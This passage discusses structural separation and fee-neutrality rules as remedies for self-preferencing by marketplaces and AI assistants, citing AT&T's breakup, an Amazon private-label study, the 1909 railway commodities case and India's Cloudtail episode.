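Under structural separation, regulators would not have to detect every small delay, because the company that controlled access would have no products of its own to favour. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Waldfogel quotes, argued for separating marketplaces from their own brands by saying, "You can be an umpire or you can own teams". In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case that was partly about how they connected competing long-distance carriers.

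The drawback is that customers lose whatever the combined company did better or more cheaply. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) tested part of this by hiding Amazon's own brands from some shoppers. Those shoppers chose similar products instead and did not search harder or go to other shops more often. This suggests that losing those brands would do shoppers little harm, at least in the short run. The result is weaker evidence about AI, because a company may improve its model by seeing how people use its own products.

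Companies also look for ways around ownership limits. In 1909 the US Supreme Court held that the 1906 ban on railways carrying their own goods did not cover coal from a company in which a railway merely held shares. In 2019 India barred foreign-owned marketplaces from hosting sellers they held a stake in. Amazon cut its holding in the parent of Cloudtail, a large seller on its Indian site, from 49 to 24 percent, and Cloudtail kept selling there.

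Even complete separation would not stop a marketplace or assistant from taking money from outside businesses. Preventing that requires limits on payments to the operator, such as a rule that it earn the same fee whichever business it recommends. The operator would then have less reason to favour anyone, but it would also lose the advertising and commission income that may keep the service free.
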